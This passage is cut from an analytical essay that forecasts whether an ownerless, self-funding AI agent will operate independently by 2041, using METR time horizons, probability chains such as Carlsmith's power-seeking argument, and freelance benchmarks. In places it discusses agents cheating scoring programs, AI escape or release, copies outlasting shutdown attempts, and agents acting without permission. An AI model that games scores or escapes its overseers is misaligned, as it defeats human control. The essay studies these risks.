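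Davidson also counted trials by growth in the number of researchers or in computing power, so that years of rapid growth count for more. Suppose, with invented figures, that the resources going into AI research doubled twenty times between 1956 and 2026 and will double ten more times by 2041. Laplace's rule then gives 10/31, or 32%, instead of the 17% it gives when each calendar year is a trial. After weighing several such counts, Davidson settled on about 8% for AGI by 2036, with a range from 1% to 18%.

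None of these counts uses information about how close AI systems have come. A forecaster who thinks 2027 will be very different from 1977 needs a measure of progress, and most people use METR's.

### How METR measures a time horizon

METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced the 50% time horizon, which measures an AI system's ability by how long people typically need for tasks that the system has a 50% chance of completing. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project called this measure "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

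METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures time horizons. METR pays skilled professionals, with about five years' experience on average, to attempt tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, it uses the geometric mean time of the successful attempts as the human time. It runs each AI agent six times on every task. It then fits each agent's results with a logistic curve, which falls in an S-shape from near 100% success to near 0% as tasks get longer, and reads off the task length at which the curve crosses 50% or 80%.

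The two hours in a two-hour horizon refer to how long a task takes people, not how long an agent can run by itself. Agents usually finish the tasks they succeed at several times faster than people do. An agent's chance of success also varies from one two-hour task to another, rather than being 50% on each. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

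In January 2026 METR (2026) published new estimates after expanding its set of tasks from 170 to 228.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (first version) | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32–106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74–201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117–480 minutes |
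| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170–729 minutes |

These values predate METR's March 2026 correction of a modelling mistake. The horizon doubled every 196 days since 2019, which METR rounds to seven months. It doubled every 131 days since 2023 (interval 107 to 161 days) and every 89 days since 2024. Changing the tasks had itself changed the trend, since the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days on the old set.

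In May 2026, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizon plot and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with the tasks it had then. METR published its next update on 20 November 2026 in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) says the update includes tasks that should take people far longer than those in the old set. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026), citing The Information, reports that recent models, including OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the time horizon doubles roughly every 3.6 months.

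### Extending the line to a work-year

If the 50% horizon was 16 hours in May 2026, it must double about seven times to reach 2,000 hours, or a year of full-time work. That would happen in late 2028 if each doubling takes four months, and in mid-2030 if each takes seven. The newer figures, a 40-hour horizon in November 2026 and a doubling time of 3.6 months, give mid-2028, only slightly earlier than the four-month estimate.

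The 80% horizon is shorter than the 50% horizon. On METR's older set of tasks, GPT-5's 80% horizon was 25 minutes and its 50% horizon was two hours and 17 minutes, according to figures relayed by tdo (2025) in *tdko's Shortform*, a LessWrong thread. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, puts the 80% horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at four hours in early 2026. Going from four hours to 2,000 takes nine doublings, so the 80% horizon would reach 2,000 hours in early 2029 if it doubles every four months, or in mid-2031 if it doubles every seven. Starting from three hours instead of four would delay these dates by less than three months.

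The 50% horizon would take until October 2041 to reach a work-year only if the doubling time averaged about 27 months, nearly four times the doubling time at the slower of the two rates. If anything like the past trend continues, the length of task an agent can handle will stop being the limiting factor long before the deadline. The fifteen-year forecast therefore depends on whether the trend continues and whether completing long tasks amounts to independence.

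*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., April 2025) extended METR's trend and projected that agents might complete week-long software tasks by early 2027. If the figure Faisal relays is right, agents reached that point a few months early. This is a success for the method, but the projection covered less than two years, and a work-year is fifty times as long as a work-week.

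### Problems with the measurements

METR needs tasks that the best models fail at. Once an agent succeeds at nearly everything in the set, the point where its success curve crosses 50% lies beyond the longest tasks, and small changes in a few results can shift it a lot. The January set had only 31 tasks that take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of them and used estimates for the rest. Adding longer tasks would let METR measure more capable agents, but those tasks are the hardest and most expensive to time. Sarma and colleagues observe that leading benchmarks often saturate within two years of release, so METR will probably have to rebuild its benchmark several times before 2041.

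Uncertainty about how long tasks take humans affects the estimated time horizons more than their trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a pseudonymous reanalysis on LessWrong, allowed for failed human attempts and for tasks that few people or nobody completed. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. The horizons could shift by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, which would move the projected date of a work-year horizon about five to eight months earlier or later. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR gave harder tasks to stronger professionals, which would make the human times for those tasks too short and bias the trend.

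Cheating is harder to deal with. An agent can sometimes get a passing score by exploiting a flaw in the scoring program without doing the work. METR searches for such runs with language models and keywords, and several people review the suspicious ones before deciding how to score them. Suppose that in 100 runs on 16-hour tasks, an agent honestly solves 35 and cheats on another 20. Its success rate is 55% if cheating counts as success, 35% if it counts as failure, and 44% (35 of the remaining 80) if METR drops those runs. Only the first rule puts the agent's horizon above 16 hours. If newer models cheat more often, the choice of rule also changes the doubling time.

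Counting cheating as failure makes sense for measuring useful work. But it could understate what an agent might do for itself, since finding a flaw in a scoring program takes skill that a rogue agent could use elsewhere.

Some doublings of the time horizon may also be easier than others. In *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, Fithian (2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises linearly with the logarithm of human time. He found that two-minute tasks are almost as hard for AI systems as 30-minute tasks, so going from three minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours. GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes, so most of the doublings between it and Claude 3.7 Sonnet fell in this easier range. Doubling times calculated from those years may therefore overstate how fast AI systems will progress through longer tasks.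 Outside that range, however, Fithian found that the relationship was nearly linear, with no sign that long tasks become disproportionately hard.

Lewis (2026) argues more broadly in *General capability* that nobody can establish that AI capability itself is growing exponentially, because no measure of it has equal steps. Temperature does have equal steps, since one more degree always means the same amount of extra heat. The work-year calculation can still hold, because it predicts task length rather than an underlying quantity of intelligence, and needs only a stable relationship between task length and time. Lewis's objection matters more when someone infers from seven doublings of task length that agents became 128 times closer to independence.

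### Clean tasks and messy work

METR's tasks are self-contained and well specified, and a program can score them, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations, familiarity with a project and other people's opinions of the result. METR found that agents did worse on messier tasks, and that their performance dropped substantially when people judged the work as a whole instead of running automatic checks.

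In the November update, METR tested judgment directly by asking models to design new AI evaluations. Its employees didn't consider any of the designs useful, Newsroom America reports. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Newsroom America connects the weakness to the way companies train their models. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful attempts, works well where a computer can check the answer and badly where success is vague or slow to appear.

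Naam tries to measure the gap with data from inside AI companies. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. He adjusted the OpenAI figure upward to account for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Horizons projected from benchmark scores are 41 times as long for Google and 33 times as long for OpenAI. Part of this gap may arise because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it might work up to ten times faster. Even a tenfold difference would leave a factor of three or four unexplained.

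A lower starting point doesn't delay the work-year by much. Going from 16 minutes to 2,000 hours takes about thirteen doublings. Starting in October 2026, these take a little over four years at four months each and seven and a half years at seven months each, so even the slower rate reaches a work-year in 2034. The doubling rate matters more, and Naam argues that it is far slower on real work than on benchmarks. If the horizon on real tasks takes more than about 14 months to double, it won't reach a work-year by October 2041.

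OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that between March and October 2026, the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, it rose from 13% to 35%. Agents did better on the longer tasks in October than on tasks half as long in March, so the length of tasks they could complete at those success rates more than doubled in seven months, which is no slower than METR's long-run trend.

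The length of task that agents can complete with high reliability may be growing much more slowly. A logistic curve through OpenAI's two figures for each month puts the 50% horizon at roughly 50 minutes in March and two and a quarter hours in October, but the 80% horizon at 13 minutes in March and 16 in October. Two points are weak evidence for a curve, especially far outside the range they cover. Still, the calculation shows how OpenAI and Naam could both be right. Agents may get better at occasionally finishing long jobs while remaining almost as likely as before to fail at short ones.

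Success also varied with the kind of work. OpenAI's agents succeeded on 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but on only 25% of those that involved writing code for the systems that run its models. A single horizon doesn't show this variation. An independent agent could choose jobs it does well, which supports the forecast, but it would also need to be competent at every task it can't avoid, such as handling its own hosting, payments and disputes.

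### Computing power and money

METR fits an exponential because it matched the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a curve that accelerates towards infinity. It doesn't fit a curve that levels off, because the early part of such a curve looks like an exponential, and tiny differences in the data would greatly change the estimated ceiling. A good exponential fit is therefore little evidence against a ceiling.

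If progress depends on ever-increasing spending, the money will eventually run out. Suppose a developer spends $1 billion on training this year and triples the amount every year. Its annual spending would reach $243 billion after five years and exceed the present annual output of the world economy after eleven. Spending can't grow that fast until 2041, but it might for long enough to produce a work-year horizon on METR's tasks.

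If progress slows gradually, the forecast dates for the benchmark and for real work move even further apart. Suppose the next doubling takes four months and each one after that takes 25% longer than the last. Agents would then reach a work-year on METR's clean tasks after seven doublings, which take five years, around 2031. Reaching it on Naam's real tasks would require thirteen doublings, which take almost 23 years, until about 2049.

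However, AI systems might speed up the research that improves them. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined this with access to the company's internal data. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that scores on Anthropic's internal capability index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with an interval from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, as Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports, but considered that share very uncertain.

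Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who think increased spending and other inputs explain much of the acceleration. They could be right even if METR is right about training compute, because a company can also spend more on staff, data and experiments. Outsiders can't settle the question, since Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. METR also warned that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it covers tasks that are easy to check. It added that the earlier growth used for comparison may have been unusually slow.

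METR saw no evidence that algorithms, computing power or data would be a serious bottleneck over the next twelve months. It had little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. Even if the conclusion is correct, twelve months is enough for only three of the seven doublings at the faster rate and fewer than two at the slower one.

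### From long tasks to a year alone

An agent with a 50% horizon of 2,000 hours would fail at half the tasks of that length, which seems too often for an agent that has to look after itself. METR doesn't measure a 99% horizon, because it would need many more very short tasks and a few broken ones could distort the result. It expects the trend to resemble those at 50% and 80%. If GPT-5's logistic curve held up to 99%, its 99% horizon would have been about half a minute, roughly 1/280 of its 50% horizon. With the same curve shape, a 99% horizon of 2,000 hours needs eight doublings beyond the seven needed at 50%. All fifteen would take five years at four months each and almost nine at seven months each, which is still before 2041. If reliability lags on real work, as it may judging by OpenAI's figures, the curve's shape will change and reaching a 99% horizon of 2,000 hours will take longer.

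But a year of unattended operation isn't a single 2,000-hour task. METR similarly counts a thousand one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. An agent could support itself with short jobs and lose only a customer when it fails at one. The length of task it can complete might then matter very little, and today's time horizons might already be long enough.

A single unrecoverable mistake, such as losing the keys to its wallet or deleting its only backup, could end an agent's independence. With a 1% daily chance of such a mistake, an agent has less than a 3% chance of lasting 365 days. At 0.1% a day, the chance is 69%. To have a 90% chance of lasting the year, the agent has to keep the daily risk below about 1 in 3,500. METR's tasks don't test this, because an agent that fails one starts the next with its tools and computing power restored.

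Running many copies of an agent can make up for the unreliability of each one. If a hundred copies each have the 1% daily risk of failure and fail independently, there is a 92% chance that at least one lasts the year. But copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, and if they all rent that model from one provider, closing a single account could stop every copy on the same day.

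## Breaking the forecast into conditions

An agent that can look after itself for a year still has to get away from its owner, pay its bills and outlast anyone who tries to shut it down. A forecaster can list everything that has to happen before an independent agent exists, give each item a probability and multiply. For three events, the rule is

P(A and B and C) = P(A) × P(B | A) × P(C | A and B),

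where the upright bar means "given that". The rule is exact for any number of events, but the forecaster has to judge each one as if the earlier ones had already happened.

The difference can be large. Suppose a forecaster gives each of five conditions, considered alone, a 70% chance. Multiplying these gives 17%. But suppose the 70% reflects uncertainty between two equally likely worlds, an easy one where each condition has a 90% chance and a hard one where each has a 50% chance. The chance that all five hold is then the average of 0.9^5 and 0.5^5, or 31%. Each condition that holds is evidence that the world is easy, so the chance of the next one rises from 70% to 76%, then 81%, 84% and 87%. Multiplying these five figures also gives 31%.

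### Five conditions for a self-sovereign agent

The sample criteria set out earlier, a year of independent operation by October 2041 and two published investigations, can be broken into five conditions.

1. *Capability.* By October 2040, some AI system can manage its own hosting, payments and repairs.
2. *Income.* Such a system can earn enough to cover its running costs.
3. *Release or escape.* By October 2040, someone lets such a system go with nobody in charge of it, or one gets out.
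4. *Survival.* At least one of these systems, or its line of copies, lasts a year despite attempts to stop it.
5. *Confirmation.* Two independent investigations publish the evidence in time.

The table gives illustrative inputs for two forecasters. The last two columns show each forecaster's total if they change only one figure, adopting the other's estimate for that condition.

| Condition | Optimist | Sceptic | Optimist's total after one change | Sceptic's total after one change |
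|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 0.95 | 0.8 | 47% | 15% |
| Income | 0.85 | 0.6 | 39% | 17% |
| Release or escape | 0.95 | 0.8 | 47% | 15% |
| Survival | 0.8 | 0.4 | 28% | 25% |
| Confirmation | 0.9 | 0.8 | 49% | 14% |
| **All five, no changes** | **55%** | **12%** | | |

Even the optimist, meaning only someone who thinks the event likely, falls well short of 70%. Reaching 70% would require the five inputs to have a geometric mean of about 0.93, and it is impossible if any input is below 0.7. If the optimist became certain of survival and changed nothing else, the total would be only 69%.

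The survival estimate affects the result most because the two forecasters disagree about it most. The probabilities are multiplied together, so a one per cent change in any of them changes the total by one per cent, regardless of its place in the chain. Debating whether capability should be 0.9 or 0.95 is therefore a poor use of time while survival could be anywhere between 0.4 and 0.8.

The sceptic and the optimist may agree about a single agent's chance of surviving and disagree only about how many agents will get free. Suppose each agent that gets free has a 5% chance of lasting a year. If ten get free, the chance that at least one lasts is 1 − 0.95^10, or 40%. If thirty do, it is 79%. The extra agents raise that chance much less if a single cause, such as a new identity check at hosting companies, would stop all thirty.

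Survival is also the condition that people are most likely to judge on the wrong assumption, by imagining the agents of 2026 against the defences of 2026. The estimate has to assume that agents already earn more than they cost and that at least one has escaped. Such an agent can afford spare servers, but its opponents will have had years to watch profitable agents at work and may have learned from a few failed escapes.

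Without the confirmation condition, the probability that the event happens, detected or not, is 61% for the optimist and 15% for the sceptic.

Someone torn evenly between the two sets should average the totals, which gives 34%. Averaging the inputs and then multiplying gives only 28%, because it ignores that the optimist's high figures go together. In *Dissolving AI Risk*, Bates considers wider uncertainty, where inputs might be wrong by several orders of magnitude. His best estimate for a catastrophe from out-of-control AGI is 1.6%, but he warns that "means are misleading" in such cases and prefers to show the whole spread of possible results. The spread shows how little anyone knows, but a person deciding what to pay for a ticket on a single event still needs the mean.

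### Carlsmith's six premises

Most published chains of this kind concern other events. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, Carlsmith (2021) estimated the chance that AI systems permanently take power from humanity by 2070. He began with systems that outperform the best humans at some tasks that confer power, such as scientific research, strategy or hacking, that make and carry out plans, and that understand what they could achieve by gaining power over people.

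| Premise, assuming those above it | Probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that would not seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in this way and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
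| They permanently disempower nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| That disempowerment is an existential catastrophe, meaning a drastic loss in the value of humanity's future | 95% | 5.1% |

In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. Even certainty about the first premise, that the systems will arrive by 2070, would lift the product only to 8%, so he must have become more worried about the later premises or about routes to disaster outside the chain.

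Carlsmith put little weight on the exact figure. Inputs he considered possible gave totals from about 1% to about 40%, and his central estimate varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and the considerations he had in mind. Opinion in the wider field is also unstable. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes how expectations of early AGI spread in late 2024, gave way to scepticism in the second half of 2025 and returned in early 2026. A forecaster who based the probability of the first premise on prevailing opinion would have revised it twice in about a year.

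In the Alignment Newsletter, Rohin Shah reports assigning his own probabilities to the premises of the same argument before looking at Carlsmith's. He got 3%, and later thought 4% was more accurate. His estimate corroborates Carlsmith's less than it seems to, because both used the same premises. If those premises leave out an important route to the outcome, both estimates are too low.

The chain gives little direct guidance on independent agents. Its fourth premise describes very destructive rogue agents, but a company could still own and host them. None of the premises describes an ownerless agent that supports itself by selling honest work. The first two premises come closest to the capability condition above, but Carlsmith's 52% estimate for them is for 2070, not 2041.

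### Ten factors for transformative AGI

*Transformative AGI by 2043 is <1% likely* (Allyn-Feuer and Sanders, 2023) used a longer chain of conditions. It was an entry in an Open Philanthropy contest, which defined AGI roughly as AI that can do nearly all valuable tasks at human cost or less.

| Event by 2043, assuming those above it | Probability |
|---|---|
| Someone invents algorithms for transformative AGI | 60% |
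| Someone invents a way for AGIs to learn faster than humans | 40% |
| Running an AGI costs less than $25 an hour for the equivalent of one human | 16% |
| Companies invent and mass-produce cheap, good robots | 60% |
| Production of chips and electricity grows massively | 46% |
| Regulation doesn't derail it | 70% |
| A delay caused by AI itself doesn't derail it | 90% |
| War doesn't derail it | 70% |
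| A pandemic doesn't derail it | 90% |
| A severe depression doesn't derail it | 95% |
| **All ten** | **0.4%** |

The first five factors alone multiply to about 1%, so being much more optimistic about politics would barely change the conclusion. Cost has the lowest probability of any factor, and setting it to 100% would raise the overall probability to 2.5%.

The 40% estimate for fast learning is based on how expensive real-world practice is. An AI system can play millions of games of Go on a computer, which also scores them. Sanders, who works at OpenAI, contrasts this with self-driving cars, whose makers have to send out fleets and pay people to supervise them. When he wrote, those cars were taking longer than teenagers to learn to drive.

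No factor has been settled, since all of them run to 2043. The evidence since 2023 is most relevant to the algorithms factor. Since GPT-4, the time horizons that METR measures have grown from minutes to many hours. This growth is a reason to raise the factor's probability above 60%, a change that Sanders had already called completely reasonable. The evidence is not conclusive, because METR tests software work and the factor covers nearly every human job. Better scores on software tasks are also weak evidence about robots, chip factories or the hourly price of replacing a worker.

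The derailment factors will be slow to test. If the risk of war is spread evenly over the period, three and a half years without a derailing war would raise the 70% estimate only to about 74%. The Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 is the kind of incident that could lead to regulation or an AI-caused delay, but we can't tell from it whether such a delay would last beyond 2043.

The total is low largely because the deadline is early. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders gave transformative AGI a 41% chance by 2100, and Sanders guessed 3% by 2053, by his own account without much thought. He also puts the probability of AGI by 2043 "much, much higher" than that of transformative AGI, which has to be cheap and widespread. A self-sovereign agent needs neither robots nor a massive expansion of chip production, and it only has to cover its own costs. A person could accept the 0.4% estimate and still think such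 an agent more likely than not by 2041.

### The multiple-stage fallacy

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders admit that a product of ten probabilities almost always comes out low. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about AI risk, thinks this problem, which he calls the multiple-stage fallacy, makes the whole method untrustworthy. Arbital's *Multiple stage fallacy* illustrates it with a forecast by the statistician Nate Silver. In August 2015 Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican nomination, reasoning that he had to pass six stages and had at best a 50% chance at each. By late March Trump had passed four. Silver's figures then implied a 25% chance of passing the other two, while prediction markets gave him 75%.

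A low estimate in August may have been reasonable, since the nomination surprised many people. The estimates for the later stages are harder to defend. A candidate who has survived until March is much stronger than the one Silver was probably picturing in August. The final stage, a fight at the party convention, proved unnecessary because Trump already had enough delegates.

Reluctance to give extreme probabilities makes this problem worse. *Generalization and the multiple stage fallacy*, an imaginary dialogue, gives the example of a claim with a true probability of 90%, split into two dozen parts. Someone who gives each part 95%, which sounds confident, ends up at 29%, and a sceptic who wants a lower number can always add more parts. To recover the 90%, they would have to give each of the original parts about 99.6%, and few people feel entitled to be that sure.

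Yudkowsky's other example was the blogger Jeff Kaufman's estimate of the chance that cryonics works, meaning that future doctors revive people frozen after death. In *Multiple Stage Fallacy?* (2016), Kaufman replied that he had made every probability conditional on the earlier ones and saw no other route to revival worth counting. He also defended the method, arguing that people who estimate a large, uncertain event directly have very little to go on, and that listing the steps makes them notice what could go wrong. Businesses routinely multiply the probabilities of successive steps to predict how many people who see an offer will buy, and he thinks this works much better than guessing the final figure.

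Businesses, though, can count how many customers drop out at each step, while nobody has counts of self-sovereign agents that earned money and then failed to survive. Silver's forecast is weak evidence against the method, since it is a single case and Yudkowsky chose it because it went wrong. *Multiple stages of fallacy* (2023) argues that the method gives systematically low answers, mainly because people underestimate how closely the stages are linked, but its author hadn't seen good evidence that this happens in practice.

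A reply to the dialogue points out that the multiplication rule is true. It argues that the two real mistakes are treating an optional stage as necessary and failing to properly imagine a world in which the earlier stages have succeeded. This seems right, so critics of a chain should say which stage is optional or which input is too low, instead of counting the stages.

In *Transformative AGI by 2043 is less than 1 likely*, the online discussion of the paper behind the 0.4% estimate, a commenter whom Sanders addresses as Paul objected that many of the ten factors can make up for one another. Better algorithms, for instance, reduce the need for cheap chips. He compared the estimate to asking whether the sum of five random quantities will be above its average. If the quantities are independent and each is as likely to be high as low, the sum has a 50% chance of being above average, while the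 chance that all five are high is only 1 in 32.

Sanders answered that the paper uses conditional probabilities. Paul replied that this doesn't help, and he was right about the example, because correct conditional probabilities still give a 1 in 32 chance that all five are high, even though the outcome never required all five. Sanders had a better answer on war. The 70% was the chance that no war delays transformative AGI past 2043, which does have to hold, rather than the chance of peace. Paul thought this made war one adjustment for delay among many, and that the list should have included developments that speed things up. They agreed that their main disagreement was about how fast AI systems would improve themselves.

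The income condition, one of the five for a self-sovereign agent, has a similar weakness. Multiplying by 0.6 excludes agents that are funded by a developer's savings or run on stolen computing, though these could meet the sample criteria. Dropping the condition would raise the sceptic's total from 12% to 20%, so a sceptic who allows for such agents should give an estimate between those two figures.

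### Alternative routes

When an event can happen in more than one way, the forecaster has to combine the routes before multiplying. For two routes,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

The release condition is met if an AI escapes by accident or is released deliberately. If the first has a 50% chance and the second 60%, adding them gives 110%, because the sum double-counts the cases in which both happen. If the two are unrelated, the chance of both is 0.5 × 0.6, or 30%. Subtracting this from 110% gives an 80% chance of at least one, which is the sceptic's figure.

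They probably aren't unrelated, since capable and widely available agents make both more likely. If the routes have probabilities *a* and *b* and a correlation of *ρ*, then

P(A and B) = *ab* + *ρ*√(*a*(1 − *a*)*b*(1 − *b*)).

With a correlation of 0.5, the chance of at least one release falls from 80% to 68%. It can't fall below 60%, the probability of the more likely route. Correlation raises the chance that several conditions all hold, but lowers the chance that at least one of several routes succeeds. A forecaster who accounts for correlation in only one of these calculations will get a biased total.

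The two routes could also be negatively correlated, for example if an early escape led governments to crack down on deliberate releases. Carlsmith expects serious incidents to set off product recalls, new laws and perhaps international agreements. At a correlation of −0.3, the chance of at least one route occurring rises to 87%. But the same crackdown would presumably make it harder for agents to survive, so the probability of all the conditions holding might not rise.

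*Disjunctive arguments can be a reverse multiple stage* describes the reverse of the multiple-stage fallacy. Someone who wants an event to look likely can list many routes to it and slightly overestimate each. Suppose a forecaster vaguely imagines ten unrelated ways for an agent to get free and gives each a 10% chance. The chance of at least one happening is then 65%. If the right figure for each is 3%, the chance is 26%. People usually say that there are many ways it could happen without writing down the calculation, which makes the overestimate harder to spot.

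Long lists of routes can also mislead because the routes may cover only some of the forecast's conditions. For example, the three origins that Ball expects for ownerless agents are all ways to get free. The agent would still have to support itself and last the year.

A forecaster can also break the opposite outcome into conditions. *Eli's review of Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?* recommends doing this for Carlsmith's question by asking what would have to go right for humanity to reach safety. Carlsmith had included such versions in an appendix, but he kept his probabilities consistent across them, so his estimate of the risk stayed at about 5%. A forecaster who started with the positive version might reach a very different estimate.

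For independent agents, such a chain might require laboratories to contain every capable system, enthusiasts to refrain from releasing one, hosting companies to screen their customers, payment firms to close suspicious accounts and police to dismantle any remaining agents. At 70% each, the chance that all five defences hold is 17%. Concluding that the chance of an independent agent is therefore 83% repeats the earlier mistake, because one defence can make up for the failure of another. For example, if the police shut down every agent within a year, it doesn't matter how many enthusiasts released one.

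Building both chains is a useful check because the probabilities that an agent will and won't appear have to add up to 100%. The sceptic's 12% for an agent and this 17% for no agent add up to only 29%, so at least one chain includes an optional step as if it were necessary, or some of the inputs are too low.

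## Evidence on whether agents can act, earn and persist without people

The probabilities in these chains are guesses, but there is now some evidence about several of them. Researchers have measured how well agents do paid work and whether they can copy themselves to other machines. In an incident in July 2026, some agents acted without permission. In nearly every case, somebody else gave the agent its budget, account or server.

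### Covering the running costs

Qu and colleagues call an agent self-funding when its expected revenue over some period at least equals its operating cost:

E[*R*] ≥ *C*_inf + *C*_tool + *C*_cloud + *C*_tx + *C*_retry.

The terms on the right are the costs of running the language model (inference), using outside tools, renting servers and storage, paying transaction fees, and repeating failed work.

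Suppose an agent attempts ten jobs a day and earns $12 for each one the client accepts. If clients accept 30% of them, it earns $36 a day on average. It spends $34 a day ($20 on inference, $3 on tools, $4 on servers, $1 on fees and $6 on retries), so it makes a profit of $2. If clients accept only 25%, it loses $4 a day. It breaks even at an acceptance rate of 34/120, or about 28%.

An agent can meet this condition and still go bankrupt, because the formula uses averages and a run of rejected jobs can use up its savings. If the agent in the example starts with $100 and the outcomes of its jobs are unrelated, it has roughly a one-in-four chance of eventually running out of money. With $300, the chance is under 2%. The survival of an agent that barely breaks even therefore depends heavily on how much money its developer leaves it.

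Qu and colleagues complain that no comprehensive benchmark measures both an agent's revenue and its costs. The best available substitute is to combine test scores with what the testers spent.

### Freelance work

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, tested agents on 240 real projects, most of them bought from freelancers who had already completed them. The projects include animations, floor plans, data analysis and product designs. The professionals took a median of 11.5 hours and a mean of 28.9 hours per project. An agent receives the client's brief and files, and human evaluators compare its work with the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects on which the evaluators judge that the agent's work is at least as good as the professional's and that a reasonable client would accept it.

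The best agent scored 2.5% when the Remote Labor Index appeared in October 2025. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 15.8%, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. The testers had also expanded the agents' resources, giving them professional software, up to 24 hours per project and a second agent to criticise drafts. They had raised the spending limit from $30 per project at launch, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*, to $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5.

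The table shows each agent's estimated earnings per attempt, assuming clients paid only for accepted work and every accepted project was worth the average price of $632.60.

| Agent | Work accepted | Spending limit per project | Revenue per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manus, best at launch | 2.5% | $30 | $16 |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | $50 | $40 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | $50 | $53 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% | $150 | $100 |

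The best acceptance rate rose more than sixfold, but revenue per dollar of the spending limit rose much less, from 53 cents for Manus to 67 cents for Fable 5. If each agent had spent the full limit, only Opus 4.8 would have covered its costs, by $3. These estimates could be too low, because agents often spent less than the limit, or too high, because the projects they succeeded at may pay less than average. Scale Labs reports that successes among the agents it first tested were concentrated in work such as sound effects, logos, report writing and data retrieval. The median project paid only $200.

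An independent agent wouldn't have to accept every kind of project. If it could find $200 jobs at which it succeeds half the time, it would earn an average of $100 per attempt and make a profit if each attempt cost less than that. In reply to people who think agents will never cover their costs, Qu and colleagues similarly argue that an agent needs to be profitable only in a narrow field, or only some of the time.

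An agent would still need to recognise good work before sending it to a client. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge that opened project files and assessed whether a client would accept the work. It approved 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while human evaluators approved 6.25%, and it overrated Opus 4.8 by a factor of 2.3. An agent with equally poor judgment would deliver a lot of unacceptable work, which would lower its ratings on a real platform.

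The Center also found that agents were no less likely to succeed on projects that took professionals longer. METR's time horizons rest on the assumption that longer tasks are harder, so forecasters can't use them to predict when agents will earn a living as freelancers. Agents still can't do some quick jobs, such as transcribing music, but they finish other jobs in minutes that would take a person hours.

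The cost of running agents is falling. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November 2026, did better than its predecessor on a test of professional work at less than a third of the cost. If Fable 5's costs fell by two thirds and nothing else changed, it would make money on the index even at its full spending limit, but competing agents would become cheaper too. In Hyperdimensional's *On the Loose*, Ball expects agents to bid down the price of gig work until it covers only what they need to keep running. A company's agent can use the same models and also has a legal identity and a bank account, so an ownerless agent would struggle to undercut it.

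The index excludes freelance projects that need direct contact with the client, and it doesn't test whether agents can find clients, negotiate fees or settle disputes. Brand and Burnham warn in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (2026) that the tasks in such benchmarks are too self-contained for high scores to imply that AI can do a whole job.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, tried to include more of this context by testing models on its own employees' regular work, such as graphic design and planning research. In *We tried to automate Epoch* (2026), Hong, Burnham and Bye report an average score of 65% for the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra. A follow-up, Hong's *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), found that none of the six models tested, including the two in its title, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Partial success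 of this kind is hard to turn into income, because few clients pay part of the fee for a partly correct report.

### Businesses and the people behind them

Running a business tests some of the skills that freelance benchmarks omit. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes a test by Andon Labs in which a model manages a simulated vending machine for a year. The model deals with dishonest suppliers, late deliveries and customers who want refunds. Its score is the average amount of money it has at the end of five runs. Andon Labs estimates that a good human strategy would make about $63,000.

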